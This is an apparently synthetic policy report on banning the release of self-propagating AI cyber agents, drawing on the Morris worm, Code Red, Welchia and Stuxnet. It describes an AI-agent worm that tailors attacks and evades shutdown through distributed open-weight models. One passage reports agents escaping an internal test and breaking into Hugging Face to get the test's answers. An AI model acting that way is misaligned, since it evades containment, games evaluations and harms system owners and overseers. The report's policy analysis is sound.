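# Proposed bans on self-propagating AI cyber agents and the precedent of network worms

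## Network worms, AI agents and what a ban would forbid

A network worm is malicious software (malware) that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. Worms first drew wide attention in 1988. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) judge that two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a new kind of worm, in which an AI program works out a separate attack for each machine it encounters. The researchers built this worm and ran it inside a sealed test network.

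That result raises the question of whether states could agree to ban the release of such programs, and whether a ban would be more workable than limiting how capable AI systems may become at hacking.

### How a worm spreads

A worm finds another machine, gains control of it, and installs a working copy of itself. The copy then repeats the process from that machine.

Code Red, which spread among Microsoft web servers in July 2001, is one of the simplest cases. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes how each infected server ran 99 parallel threads that generated random internet addresses and tried the same attack on each one, so nobody had to pick the victims. The attack infected any vulnerable server it reached, and the new copy began generating addresses of its own.

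Random guessing, or scanning, is only one way to find machines. An attacker can prepare a list of targets in advance. The 1988 worm used addresses stored on machines it had already infected, and other worms wait for victims to contact them. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, point out that worms that wait produce no unusual traffic while looking for victims, whereas scanning is very noticeable.

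Taking control of a system depends on a vulnerability, which is a flaw that weakens its security, and an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses the flaw. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. Exploits vary greatly in strength, and some work only if a user opens an attachment. Halstead and Righetti reserve the name "elite exploits" for those that need no action from the victim, let the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator rights, and work against more than ten million systems. They argue that making one is much harder than the rest of the work of building a destructive worm, and they think this is the main reason less skilled attackers no longer launch large worms.

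A worm's payload is the code that does the intended damage or spying, separate from the code that spreads the worm. The version of Code Red that spread widely carried a payload that aimed a flood of traffic at the White House website. But when Weaver and colleagues surveyed worms in 2003, they found that by far the most common case was a worm with no payload or one that did not work. A worm can spread without a working payload, whereas a mistake in the spreading code usually stops it. Worms with no payload still did harm by clogging networks and overloading machines, so a rule that covered only destructive payloads would have missed much of what worms have done.

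### Why the growth is explosive and then stops

Suppose 1,000 machines on a network share one unpatched flaw, and each copy of a worm infects R other machines an hour while almost all of the vulnerable machines are still clean. In this example, R is 1. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts land on machines it has already infected, so the number of new infections in any hour equals the number of copies, times R, times the share of vulnerable machines still clean.

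| Hour | Infected machines | New infections in that hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 8 | 226 | 106 |
| 9 | 401 | 175 |
| 10 | 641 | 240 |
| 11 | 871 | 230 |
| 12 | 983 | 112 |
| 13 | 1,000 | 16 |

For the first several hours the total doubles every hour, which is exponential growth. In the tenth hour, 401 copies make 240 new ones. In the thirteenth, 983 copies make only 16, because almost no uninfected machines are left. If the total had kept doubling, it would have reached 8,192 machines by then.

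Staniford and colleagues wrote the same idea as an equation in continuous time:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here *a* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, *t* is time in hours, and *K* plays the part of R, the number of machines that one copy can find and infect per hour at the start. The solution is

a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T)))

where *T* is the moment at which half of the vulnerable machines have fallen. This is the logistic curve, an S-shape long familiar from the study of epidemics. The model is crude. It assumes that nobody patches anything during the outbreak and that every machine is equally easy to reach, and its makers describe the constant *K* as only an approximation.

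The model still fitted Code Red fairly well. Staniford and colleagues used hourly counts of the probes reaching one outside organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and found a *K* of about 1.8. The curve flattened a few hours before a timer in the worm's code made the worm stop at midnight. Code Red infected about 360,000 machines, according to Weaver and colleagues, out of an estimated ten million that ran the same server software. The evidence suggested that these were nearly all the vulnerable servers reachable from the public internet.

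The worm became active again on 1 August, this time with a *K* of about 0.7. Since the code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level, which means that owners had fixed more than half of them in eleven days. When a worm guesses addresses at random, patching reduces both the number of machines it can infect and the speed at which it spreads, since each guess is less likely to reach a vulnerable machine.

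### What an AI agent adds

All of this depends on the worm having a fixed set of exploits. Some worms carried several. Nimda, released two months after Code Red, probably had at least five ways of spreading, including email attachments and back doors left by an earlier worm, but its author had chosen them all beforehand. Guan and colleagues write that patching the finite set of flaws an ordinary worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt it.

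An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan and act over many steps. The language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and it can produce commands and computer code as well as prose. Guan and colleagues built an agent that connects such a model to a memory, which stores information the agent has gathered about a machine, and to tools for opening sessions on other machines and moving files to them. The model generates a step, the tools carry it out, and the model uses the result to generate the next step. If an attack fails, the agent can revise it or try a different one. In the rest of this report, "AI worm" means a worm in which such an agent chooses how to attack each machine while the worm spreads.

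Many of the openings an agent can use, such as passwords reused across services, are not software flaws that a vendor can patch. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team behind the experiment, gives this example and that of a badly configured database in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*.

In the earlier example, a network had 1,000 machines with one shared flaw. If it also has 3,000 machines with various other weaknesses, an ordinary worm never touches those 3,000, and patching the shared flaw everywhere stops it. An AI worm that can find a way into a third of the 3,000 could infect 2,000 machines in total, and the same patch would still leave it 1,000. The AI worm therefore raises the possible peak of the infection curve and makes that peak much harder to lower.

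AI need not make a worm spread faster. Working out an attack takes time and computing power, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic expect that an AI worm running on household devices would take days to copy itself, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*. Each copy of the Code Red worm initially infected nearly two machines an hour.

If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can refuse the requests or close the account. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so no company can cut off access in this way. The Toronto worm installed an open-weight model on captured machines that had a suitable graphics processor, and copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines. As a result, there was no single point at which a defender could shut down the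 whole worm.

Having to carry a model makes it harder for an agent to spread, though, because the weights are large. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that in Anthropic's own tests in October 2026, the models that could do the copying reliably were too large for cheap consumer devices. The article concludes that the threat is not practical for such devices at present, but the gap between model size and device capacity could narrow.

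### Viruses, botnets and human intruders

People use "worm" and "virus" loosely, and specialists are only slightly more consistent. A virus, as usually defined, attaches itself to a file and needs a user to open or pass on that file, while a worm spreads by itself. Weaver and colleagues use this distinction but concede that it is "not all that sharp". InformIT's *Strategies of Computer Worms* treats worms as a subclass of viruses, and adds that even members of a professional body of antivirus researchers disagree about what counts as a worm. A ban that relied on the word would be open to the same dispute. Self-propagation, in which a program itself makes working copies on other machines, is a more useful concept for a ban.

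A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls, regardless of how they were hijacked. Attackers have often used worms to build botnets, but they can also build one without a worm, by breaking into each device from a central server.

In other intrusions, a person chooses a target and tries one way in after another. Skilled teams have always been able to tailor attacks like this, but it takes time, so they have reserved it for valuable targets. Worms took little effort to run but could enter only machines with the right flaw. Guan and colleagues argue that AI worms remove this trade-off. Papernot gives the example of a corner coffee shop, whose neglected computer was never worth a hacker's time but now becomes a convenient base for attacks on more valuable targets.

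An AI agent can also break into a system without being a worm. NDTV reported that in July 2026 programs running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, apparently in search of the test's answers. The intrusion was serious and no person steered it, but a ban on self-propagation would cover a case like this only if the agents had also set up working copies of themselves on the machines they entered.

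### What a treaty could forbid

A treaty against AI worms could apply at several stages, from development to outbreak. A ban on development would forbid anyone to write such a program. It would have prevented the Toronto experiment, which produced the main public evidence about how AI worms behave. A ban on possession would make it unlawful to keep one, which is awkward because anyone can copy the files in seconds. Guan and colleagues restrict access to their code and are working with their university on a way for vetted researchers to request it. Under a possession ban, each of those researchers would need an exemption. Rules on testing could allow experiments inside sealed networks and forbid them anywhere else.

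A ban on release is the narrowest of these. It applies when somebody lets the program loose on machines whose owners have not agreed to it. Papernot stresses that even an agent able to replicate by itself starts with a human who launches it, so there is normally a person who broke the rule. The release is a violation however much or little damage follows. The first version of Code Red never infected many machines, because a faulty random number generator made all its copies work through the same addresses. The corrected version appeared six days later and spread across the internet. Releasing either version would have violated the ban.

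A rule of this type is a conduct ban, which forbids something people do. A capability limit restricts how powerful an AI system may be, or how much computing power may be used to train it, regardless of how the system is used. In *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, Fei (2026) proposes a conduct ban in which the United States and China would agree to limits on using AI-enabled worms against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. Such an agreement would not restrict which models either country could build.

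Other current proposals base a developer's duties on what its AI system can do. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports on an open letter, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, that asks developers to initially isolate advanced models from outside networks and submit to independent oversight. These duties would apply because a model could carry out cyberattacks, even if its developer had never attacked anyone, but they would not limit the model's capabilities.

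Several AI companies already use similar thresholds. They test their models for dangerous skills and promise extra safeguards once a model passes a threshold. Agreeing on where to set it is hard, and Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB53 law defines a risk as catastrophic at $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

A capability limit can take effect before any harm occurs, but it also restricts defenders, who need the same skill at finding weaknesses in order to repair them. Guan and colleagues, for example, suggest adapting their worm to find and patch vulnerabilities. A conduct ban allows that work but leaves everyone with the means to break the ban. Once people have downloaded a capable open-weight model, limits on its developer cannot recall it, and a conduct ban is one of the few rules that still apply to the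 people who run it.

Some expect a ban on spreading to be easier to check than a capability limit, because a spreading worm has to reach machines its author does not control. Code Red's probes, for example, reached an outside organisation that could chart the outbreak hour by hour. An unreleased model stays on its developer's computers, so outsiders can measure its hacking skill only if the developer gives them access.

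## The Morris worm and other worms released without intent to harm

A ban on release would apply equally to authors who mean no harm. Such authors have a poor record of predicting what their worms would do, which is a reason to include them, though that may seem harsh.

### The experiments at Xerox

Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in California, named their "worm" programs after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, a program that nobody can kill once it is loose in a network. They first described their work in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980). *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) describes how one of the programs got out of control.

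The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and the worm used the many that stood idle at night. Each copy, called a segment, checked whether other machines were free and loaded itself onto one that was. The segments exchanged regular status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found a replacement. The worm did not break into machines, because an Alto would restart over the network only if it accepted the request. The researchers also left out the code for writing to disks so that colleagues need not worry about their files. The program was not malware, and a ban on releasing worms onto machines without their owners' consent would not have covered it.

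One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If somebody restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. They guessed that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every new segment crashed as it started. The worm was designed to stay at a fixed size, and because crashed segments could not report, the surviving segments kept looking for replacements and spread the worm through the whole building.

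Some of the machines were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which ones were still running the worm. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every segment of the worm halt. They sent it and the worm stopped, leaving 100 crashed machines.

They later found other ways for a worm to outgrow its limit. If a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnected the middle, each segment would lose contact with the other and recruit a new partner. When the cable was reconnected, there would be two worms. Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information, had a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly failed to hear from the others, and wrote a separate "worm watcher" program that could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After this test period the worms ran without fault, one of them for over a month. So authors can learn to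 control a worm, at least on a network they can observe, where the machines are similar and the owners cooperate.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread to machines he did not control on the Internet, then mainly a network for researchers. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard his case, wrote in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He planned for the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice, according to the court.

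The Morris worm had four ways to enter a machine. A widely used mail program had a testing mode that let outsiders send it commands. A program for looking up users accepted more text than it had room for, and the excess could overwrite memory so that the machine ran it as instructions. Many machines also let in users from other machines on a trusted list without asking for a password. Where these methods failed, the worm guessed passwords, starting with variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's spelling dictionary. Spafford (1989) writes in *The Internet Worm* that the worm guessed more than half of the passwords at some sites with this simple method.

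The Morris worm worked only on VAX and Sun 3 computers running versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. It contained no code to destroy or alter data. The harm came from the number of copies that piled up on each machine.

Morris had seen that danger. Each new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running on the same machine, and if so, one of the two would quit. But he worried that defenders would write a decoy that answered the check, which would have made any machine immune. So he added an exception. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, who helped take the worm apart at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that a new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check altogether. (The court describes the exception a little differently, as a copy made on every seventh "yes", but the people who read the code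 are the better witnesses here.)

Morris also counted on restarts, because shutting a machine down cleared the worm from it. The court notes that owners typically did this every week or two. If new copies reached an infected machine seven times a week, on average six would run the check and quit, and one would skip it and stay. The machine would collect one or two extra copies before its next restart, which hardly anyone would notice. If new copies arrived seven times an hour, an average of one would stay every hour, and after a day the machine would be running 25 copies.

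That still leaves out the attacks launched by the extra copies. Say that each machine in a cluster holds *n* copies, and that each copy sends seven new ones an hour to its neighbours. Each machine then receives 7*n* new copies an hour and keeps one in seven of them:

new permanent copies per hour = 7*n* × 1/7 = *n*

The number of copies on each machine doubles every hour, from one to 32 in five hours. These rates are made up, and a real machine would slow down under the load, which would slow the attacks. But Eichin and Rochlis thought that a machine with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies. Morris's rule was safe only if copies met rarely, and they met often because the worm spread so successfully.

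Spafford judged the one-in-seven rule to be the likely main cause of the overload, but the check also had other faults. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of one another, most of them became immune to later checks. The check could also time out on heavily loaded machines, where it was needed most. Even a copy that had lost the check kept attacking for a while before it quit.

The Xerox worm had a stop message. Spafford found none in Morris's code. An author who feared decoys would have reason to leave one out, since a defender might also be able to use it to halt the worm. An author who breaks into other people's machines therefore has a reason to weaken the features meant to contain the worm.

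### How many machines, and how much damage

The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 machines on the Internet goes back to a television interview. On the evening of 3 November, two MIT officials told a camera crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that about 10% of the 2,000 at MIT were infected. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10% to the whole Internet, and many did not say where it came from.

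*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, states that nobody made an official count of infected machines. It notes that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT, and cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet and estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. The researcher put the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. Most of this was staff time and lost computing time, since the worm did no lasting damage.

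Informed estimates of the number of infections differed by a factor of up to six, and a single expert's estimate of the cost spanned a factor of 100, even though the network was tiny by later standards. A rule that applied only above some level of damage would have been very hard to apply to this case, because the damage was much harder to establish than the release of the worm.

### The warning that arrived too late

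When Morris saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. Sudduth posted an anonymous message at 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, about ten and a half hours after the apparent release, listing three steps to stop the worm. The steps were sound, and one of them concerned the flaw in the user lookup program, which the teams studying the worm had not yet found.

Almost nobody read the message in time. Many sites had shut down their mail to keep the worm out, and a relay on the message's route was down for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay there at 20 hours, but the timestamps they reproduce imply nearly 47. The message reached MIT just before six on Saturday morning. According to the GAO report, most sites had got rid of the worm by Friday evening.

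They owed this to programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere, who had worked out the repairs on their own. The Berkeley group had its first countermeasures by 5 a.m. on Thursday. Sites that had disconnected themselves were slow to hear of these countermeasures too. Morris had no way to call the worm back, and the disruption it caused also cut off the channel he tried to use to help.

### The conviction and the first emergency team

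A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

On appeal, Morris's lawyers argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit disagreed in 1991, ruling that the government had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the loss. Morris also argued that he was a legitimate user of the network, with permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and had at most exceeded that permission. The judges replied that he had used the mail and lookup programs for something other than their purpose, and that he had designed the worm to spread to machines where he had no account.

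That reasoning suits a conduct ban well. Permission to run a program on one machine does not extend to the machines it copies itself to, and prosecutors need not establish what the programmer hoped would happen. Motives are also hard to infer from code. Spafford wrote in 1989 that nobody could tell from the program why Morris had released it. He noted that the worm contained no destructive commands, but also that effort had gone into hiding it, and he thought the release was unlikely to have been an accident.

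The worm also showed that there was no one to call in such an emergency. Participants at a meeting the following week concluded that informal contacts among Unix experts had stopped it, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre. No one acted on this recommendation until late November, when an intruder broke into a machine on a military network. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (later the CERT Coordination Center) at Carnegie Mellon University. At first it covered only two of the Internet's several hundred networks. Similar teams later became common around the world, and they would be an obvious place to report a violation of a ban on worms.

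### Welchia, the worm that patched machines

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread among Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A week later another worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Nobody has publicly identified Welchia's author, so a benevolent motive can only be inferred from what the code did, although it is hard to think of another reason to install the patch.

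Welchia often repaired the machines it infected, but its search for more machines to repair caused problems. Each copy sent pings, short messages that check whether a machine is there, to long runs of addresses. A patched machine could not catch Blaster again, but Welchia stayed on it and kept pinging. When an organisation had many infected machines, the pings clogged its network. Welchia disrupted the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps and check-in at Air Canada.

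The worm's author had programmed it to remove itself once a machine's clock reached 2004. That date was more than four months away when the worm was released, and the worst congestion came in the first days. Some proposals would legally require expiry dates like this one. An expiry date limits how long a worm lasts, but not how much traffic it produces before then.

Welchia also complicates the case for exempting defensive programs from a ban. It fixed a real flaw on machines whose owners had left it unpatched, but it did so without their permission, and some of their networks went down as a result.

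### Would more testing have helped?

Morris tested his work before the release. Mail logs at Cornell show attempts at the mail attack from 19 October, two weeks earlier, and officials told Spafford that they had records of earlier versions running on campus machines. But Morris misjudged how often thousands of copies would encounter one another. A calculation like the one above might have revealed this mistake, which a trial on a handful of machines could not have done.

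The MIT team wanted to observe the worm running in a controlled environment. Their workstations depended on so many network services that building a fully isolated copy of the system would have taken too long, so they settled for a small test network behind a bridge.

These cases are weak evidence that a state would misjudge a weapon it had tested thoroughly. A state has more time and money than a graduate student, so it can build a replica of its target's network, rehearse for months and pay people to look for errors. The Xerox worms ran properly once their creators had studied the failures, and there is no reason to think that a well-funded military team would learn less. The cases are also a skewed sample, because people write much less about a worm that spreads as planned and then stops.

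Such testing would still miss some of the errors, though, because a replica of one target does not show how many vulnerable machines there are elsewhere, how they connect, or what their owners will do in a panic. A state can learn a good deal from a rehearsal about what its worm will do to the intended target, but much less about what a stray copy will do on machines not included in the replica.

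## How Stuxnet spread beyond its target

Stuxnet was a worm built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Its makers had the time and money for testing that Morris could not have done. *Stuxnet Dossier*, a report by the security company Symantec last revised in February 2011, estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed six months to write the worm, and concluded that they must have had a copy of the plant's control equipment to test it on. No one has shown that the payload did damage anywhere other than Natanz, and it may not have done any there, but the worm spread to about 100,000 computers around the world.

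### Why the attackers needed a worm

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Frequency converters set the speed of the motors, and small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers direct the converters. Engineers write the instructions for Siemens controllers on ordinary Windows computers, using a program called Step 7, and load the instructions onto the controllers through a cable.

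Those Windows computers seldom have an internet connection, and many aren't connected even to the plant's internal network, so an attacker usually cannot reach them from outside or control a program once it is inside. Symantec reconstructed the likely plan from the code. The attackers would infect a computer near the plant, and the worm would copy itself across the local network. Eventually an engineer would carry a copy on a USB drive to a computer used for programming controllers. When that computer connected to the right controller, the worm would rewrite the controller's instructions.

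Unlike Code Red, which copied itself to reach as many servers as possible, Stuxnet copied itself to find a handful of controllers that its makers could not reach directly. The makers could not know which drive would finally carry it to those controllers, or when. Each copy had to contain everything needed for the sabotage, because they could not count on sending it orders. When two infected computers on a network made contact, the one with the older version of Stuxnet installed the newer one.

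### The version that needed an insider

The earliest known version of Stuxnet differed considerably from the one that became famous. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates that version's control servers to November 2005. Somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but Symantec didn't publish an analysis of it until more than five years later.

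This version could spread only by infecting Step 7 project files, where engineers keep their work. It reached another computer when somebody transferred an infected file by USB drive or email. It exploited no flaw in Windows, so it could not spread through computers that lacked the Siemens software.

Its payload closed most of the valves that let gas in and out of the centrifuges while gas kept flowing into the system, to raise the pressure to five times its normal level. It first compared the labels that the plant's engineers had given their equipment with the layout at Natanz, where each group of 164 centrifuges is arranged in 15 stages. It waited for about a month of steady operation, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back to the operators during the attack.

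Because the worm spread so weakly, it had to start close to its target. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) reports that the attackers recruited an insider, who visited Natanz several times and noted how its systems were set up. The attackers adjusted the code to match, and an infected USB drive then carried it into the plant. This account is second-hand, based on a 2019 news report, but it fits the code. A copy inside an isolated network had few chances to escape if it could leave only through Step 7 files. The 2007 upload shows that at least one copy reached someone who either did not recognise it or wanted to know whether antivirus programs would detect it.

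### The release through five companies

In June 2009 the attackers switched to a version that changed the speed of the centrifuges and spread far more aggressively. McDonald and colleagues take the change as a sign that the first version had not fully achieved its makers' goals. The industrial security specialist Ralph Langner attributes it to greater ambition, arguing in *To kill a centrifuge* (2013) that the makers realised between 2008 and 2009 that they had found something much bigger than a way to delay Iran's nuclear programme. Neither explanation is based on testimony from anyone involved.

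According to Kaminska and colleagues, the attackers no longer had an insider, so they infected outside contractors instead. This stage is unusually well documented because each copy of the worm recorded which computers it had passed through and when it infected them. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The Russian security company Kaspersky later inferred the companies' identities from the recorded network names. The inference is fairly safe, since some of the networks bore the company's name.

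| Company, as identified by Kaspersky | First infections |
|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
| Neda | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | July 2009 |
| Kala Electric | May 2010 (three computers) |

Most of these companies built industrial automation systems, and Kaspersky describes Kala Electric as a major developer of Iran's centrifuges. It is less clear how the worm got into the companies. The first infection came only 12 hours after the makers compiled that version, and in *Stuxnet Patient Zero* Kaspersky doubts that anyone could have delivered a USB drive so quickly. A wrongly set clock on the makers' computer or the infected one would also explain the short interval.

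Once inside a company, the new version could spread in several ways. From March 2010 it exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let it infect a computer when a user viewed the contents of an infected USB drive. On local networks it spread through shared folders, a flaw in the printing service, an older file-sharing flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and a password that Siemens had built into its database software. It still infected Step 7 files.

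Stuxnet spread within local networks and through drives and files that people carried. Unlike Code Red, it did not search the internet for victims. Yet the 12,000 infections that Symantec traced involved some 1,800 separate network domains. The worm could pass from contractors to their other customers, and from those customers to their business partners.

Stuxnet infected a computer at Behpajooh on 23 March 2010. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, suggests that the computer was a laptop that joined the company network only occasionally, because its network address changed a few days later. On 24 April the worm spread to a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, a large manufacturer with many computers and connections to companies around the world. By that summer, Kaspersky reports, it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

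The March version accounts for 69% of the infections that Symantec traced. Behpajooh was also infected in June 2009 and May 2010, but the worm hardly spread either time. The June 2009 version had fewer ways of spreading, but the May 2010 version was almost identical to the March one. Symantec suggests that the March copy may have started in a department with laxer security, but warns that the few recovered samples may give a skewed picture. If the suggestion is right, whether nearly the same program stayed local or spread worldwide depended on which computer it infected first. Its makers could not have predicted which would happen by testing it on a replica of Natanz.

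Between 20 July and 29 September 2010, Symantec monitored traffic to Stuxnet's two control servers and counted about 100,000 infected computers trying to contact them from more than 155 countries, with some 60% in Iran. The true total was higher, because the count leaves out computers without internet access, the kind the worm was built to reach. Symantec also stopped seeing new infections from Iran on 22 August, most likely because Iran had begun to block connections to the servers.

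### Limits on the payload

Stuxnet's makers strictly limited which equipment its payload would affect. When the worm reached a computer running Step 7, it examined the controllers connected to that computer. Symantec found that it altered a controller only if the controller was a Siemens S7-315-2 with a particular communications module and directed at least 33 frequency converters from two manufacturers, Fararo Paya in Tehran and Vacon in Finland.

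Water systems and gas pipelines use frequency converters too, so the payload also required the converters to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, the range in which Natanz was known to run its centrifuges. It monitored them for about 13 days until it had enough readings in that range. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes and returned to normal operation. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz for about 50 minutes, then set it to 1,064 hertz. The operators' screens showed previously recorded normal values throughout.

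Kaminska and colleagues report that Stuxnet did not deliver its payload outside Natanz. They cite the US oil company Chevron, which found the worm on its systems but suffered no damage.

The code was not quite as careful as that record suggests. The later versions still contained an unfinished remnant of the valve attack, aimed at a larger Siemens controller. The remnant lacked a part it needed to run as an attack, but the worm could still alter three bytes in a controller that contained a data block with a certain number, without checking what equipment the controller was running. Symantec warned that this might corrupt the controller's operation, but reported no case in which it had.

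### Limits on the spread

Stuxnet also had limits on its spread, but they were much less effective. An infected USB drive could infect three computers before the worm deleted itself from the drive, and an infected computer stopped putting the worm on new drives after 21 days. Symantec's analysis of the code confirms both limits. They allowed more spread than they appear to, because each of the three computers could infect new drives during its 21 days, and each of those drives could infect three more computers.

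Suppose that every infected computer passes the worm to a single USB drive, and that each drive infects its full three computers. The first computer leads to 3 more, those lead to 9, and so on. After ten rounds the total is

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^10 = (3^11 − 1) / 2 = 88,573

Most drives are never plugged into three vulnerable computers, so real growth would be slower. But the worm dies out only if each infected computer infects, on average, fewer than one other, and a limit of three per drive does not ensure that. A computer could also infect more than one drive in 21 days, and the limit had no effect on copies that spread over a network. Symantec saw many chains in which each computer infected only one other. It attributed this partly to the limit, but thought that missing samples explained more of the pattern.

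Stuxnet's expiry date was 24 June 2012. If a computer's clock showed a later date, the worm would not install itself, and infected computers would stop copying it to USB drives. Symantec confirms this. But that was more than two years after the March version was released, and by then the worm had long since spread around the world and become public. Welchia's expiry date came too late for the same reason. Stuxnet's makers may have wanted a long period because they could not know how long the worm would take to reach the right controller.

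Two other features could have contained the worm better. Stuxnet would not infect a computer that had a certain value in its Windows settings, which Symantec thought was probably a "do not infect" marker. Anyone who knew of the marker could have used it to protect a machine, a weakness Morris had feared in his own worm. Stuxnet also had a routine for removing itself from a computer, and its control servers could send new programs to any infected machine that was online. Kaminska and colleagues note that the attackers most likely could have deleted the worm from computers outside the target but chose not to. Proposals for a treaty requiring such safeguards would therefore have to make states use them as well as build them in.

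### Discovery and its cost

On 17 June 2010, less than three months after the March infection at Behpajooh, the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported a new worm that spread through shortcut files. In July Verisign revoked two digital certificates that the attackers had stolen from Taiwanese hardware makers to make their files look legitimate. Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw on 2 August and the printing flaw on 14 September. Two days later Langner's team announced that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Langner recalls that nobody wanted to believe this for months. By the end of September Symantec had published a long analysis of the code.

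Stuxnet had used four flaws for which no patch existed, an unusually large number for one piece of malware, and its makers lost all of them. Two of the flaws had already been exposed, which made the loss slightly smaller. Symantec found that a security magazine had described the printing flaw in April 2009 and that other malware had used the shortcut flaw in 2008, although Microsoft had patched neither. The attackers also lost their control servers and the secrecy that any further attack at Natanz depended on. Symantec thought they had probably completed their initial attack by then.

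Stuxnet's exposure also taught others how to carry out similar attacks. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quotes Langner's view that the worm showed later attackers how to reach a well-defended plant through its contractors, who were easier to infect and had legitimate access. In Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*, Langner warns that somebody could package this kind of attack code into simple tools, so that using it would take far less skill than writing it.

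Criminals soon copied Stuxnet's shortcut exploit into ordinary malware, but imitation of the sabotage came more slowly. The code that attacked controllers required knowledge of a particular plant, and Symantec did not expect masses of similar attacks to follow. The closest relative to appear was Duqu, a spying program that researchers found in 2011. According to Chien, OMurchu and Falliere's *W32.Duqu* (2012), Duqu's creators either also wrote Stuxnet or had access to its source code, which was not public. Duqu is therefore poor evidence that outsiders had learned from the published analyses. Symantec found in *W32.Duqu* (2011) that Duqu did not replicate by itself and had reached only a limited number of organisations. If the same people made both programs, they did not always think self-replication was worth the risk of exposure.

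Analysts still disagree about what the attackers gained in return. The usual estimate is that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the turn of 2010. That was more than normal breakage would explain, but this type of centrifuge often failed on its own. McDonald and colleagues compared the plant's production with the dates of Stuxnet's different versions. They pointed to periods when output dipped, or when the plant got less enriched uranium from the same amount of gas, but they could not say whether the valve attack had ever succeeded. Sceptics reply that Iran's output of enriched uranium continued to grow in 2010. The payload was designed to make sabotage look like unreliable machinery, with brief attacks weeks apart and false readings on the screens, so outsiders have little chance of telling the two apart.

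### A discriminating weapon, or a loss of control

Kaminska and colleagues regard Stuxnet as a discriminating weapon, and their proposed norm for state behaviour would permit it. They consider a worm indiscriminate if it both spreads and cannot distinguish its target from other systems before delivering its payload. They think Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz was very likely unintentional, but that its payload was deliberately restrained. They quote Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, who felt that "a team of Washington lawyers" might have written or governed the code.

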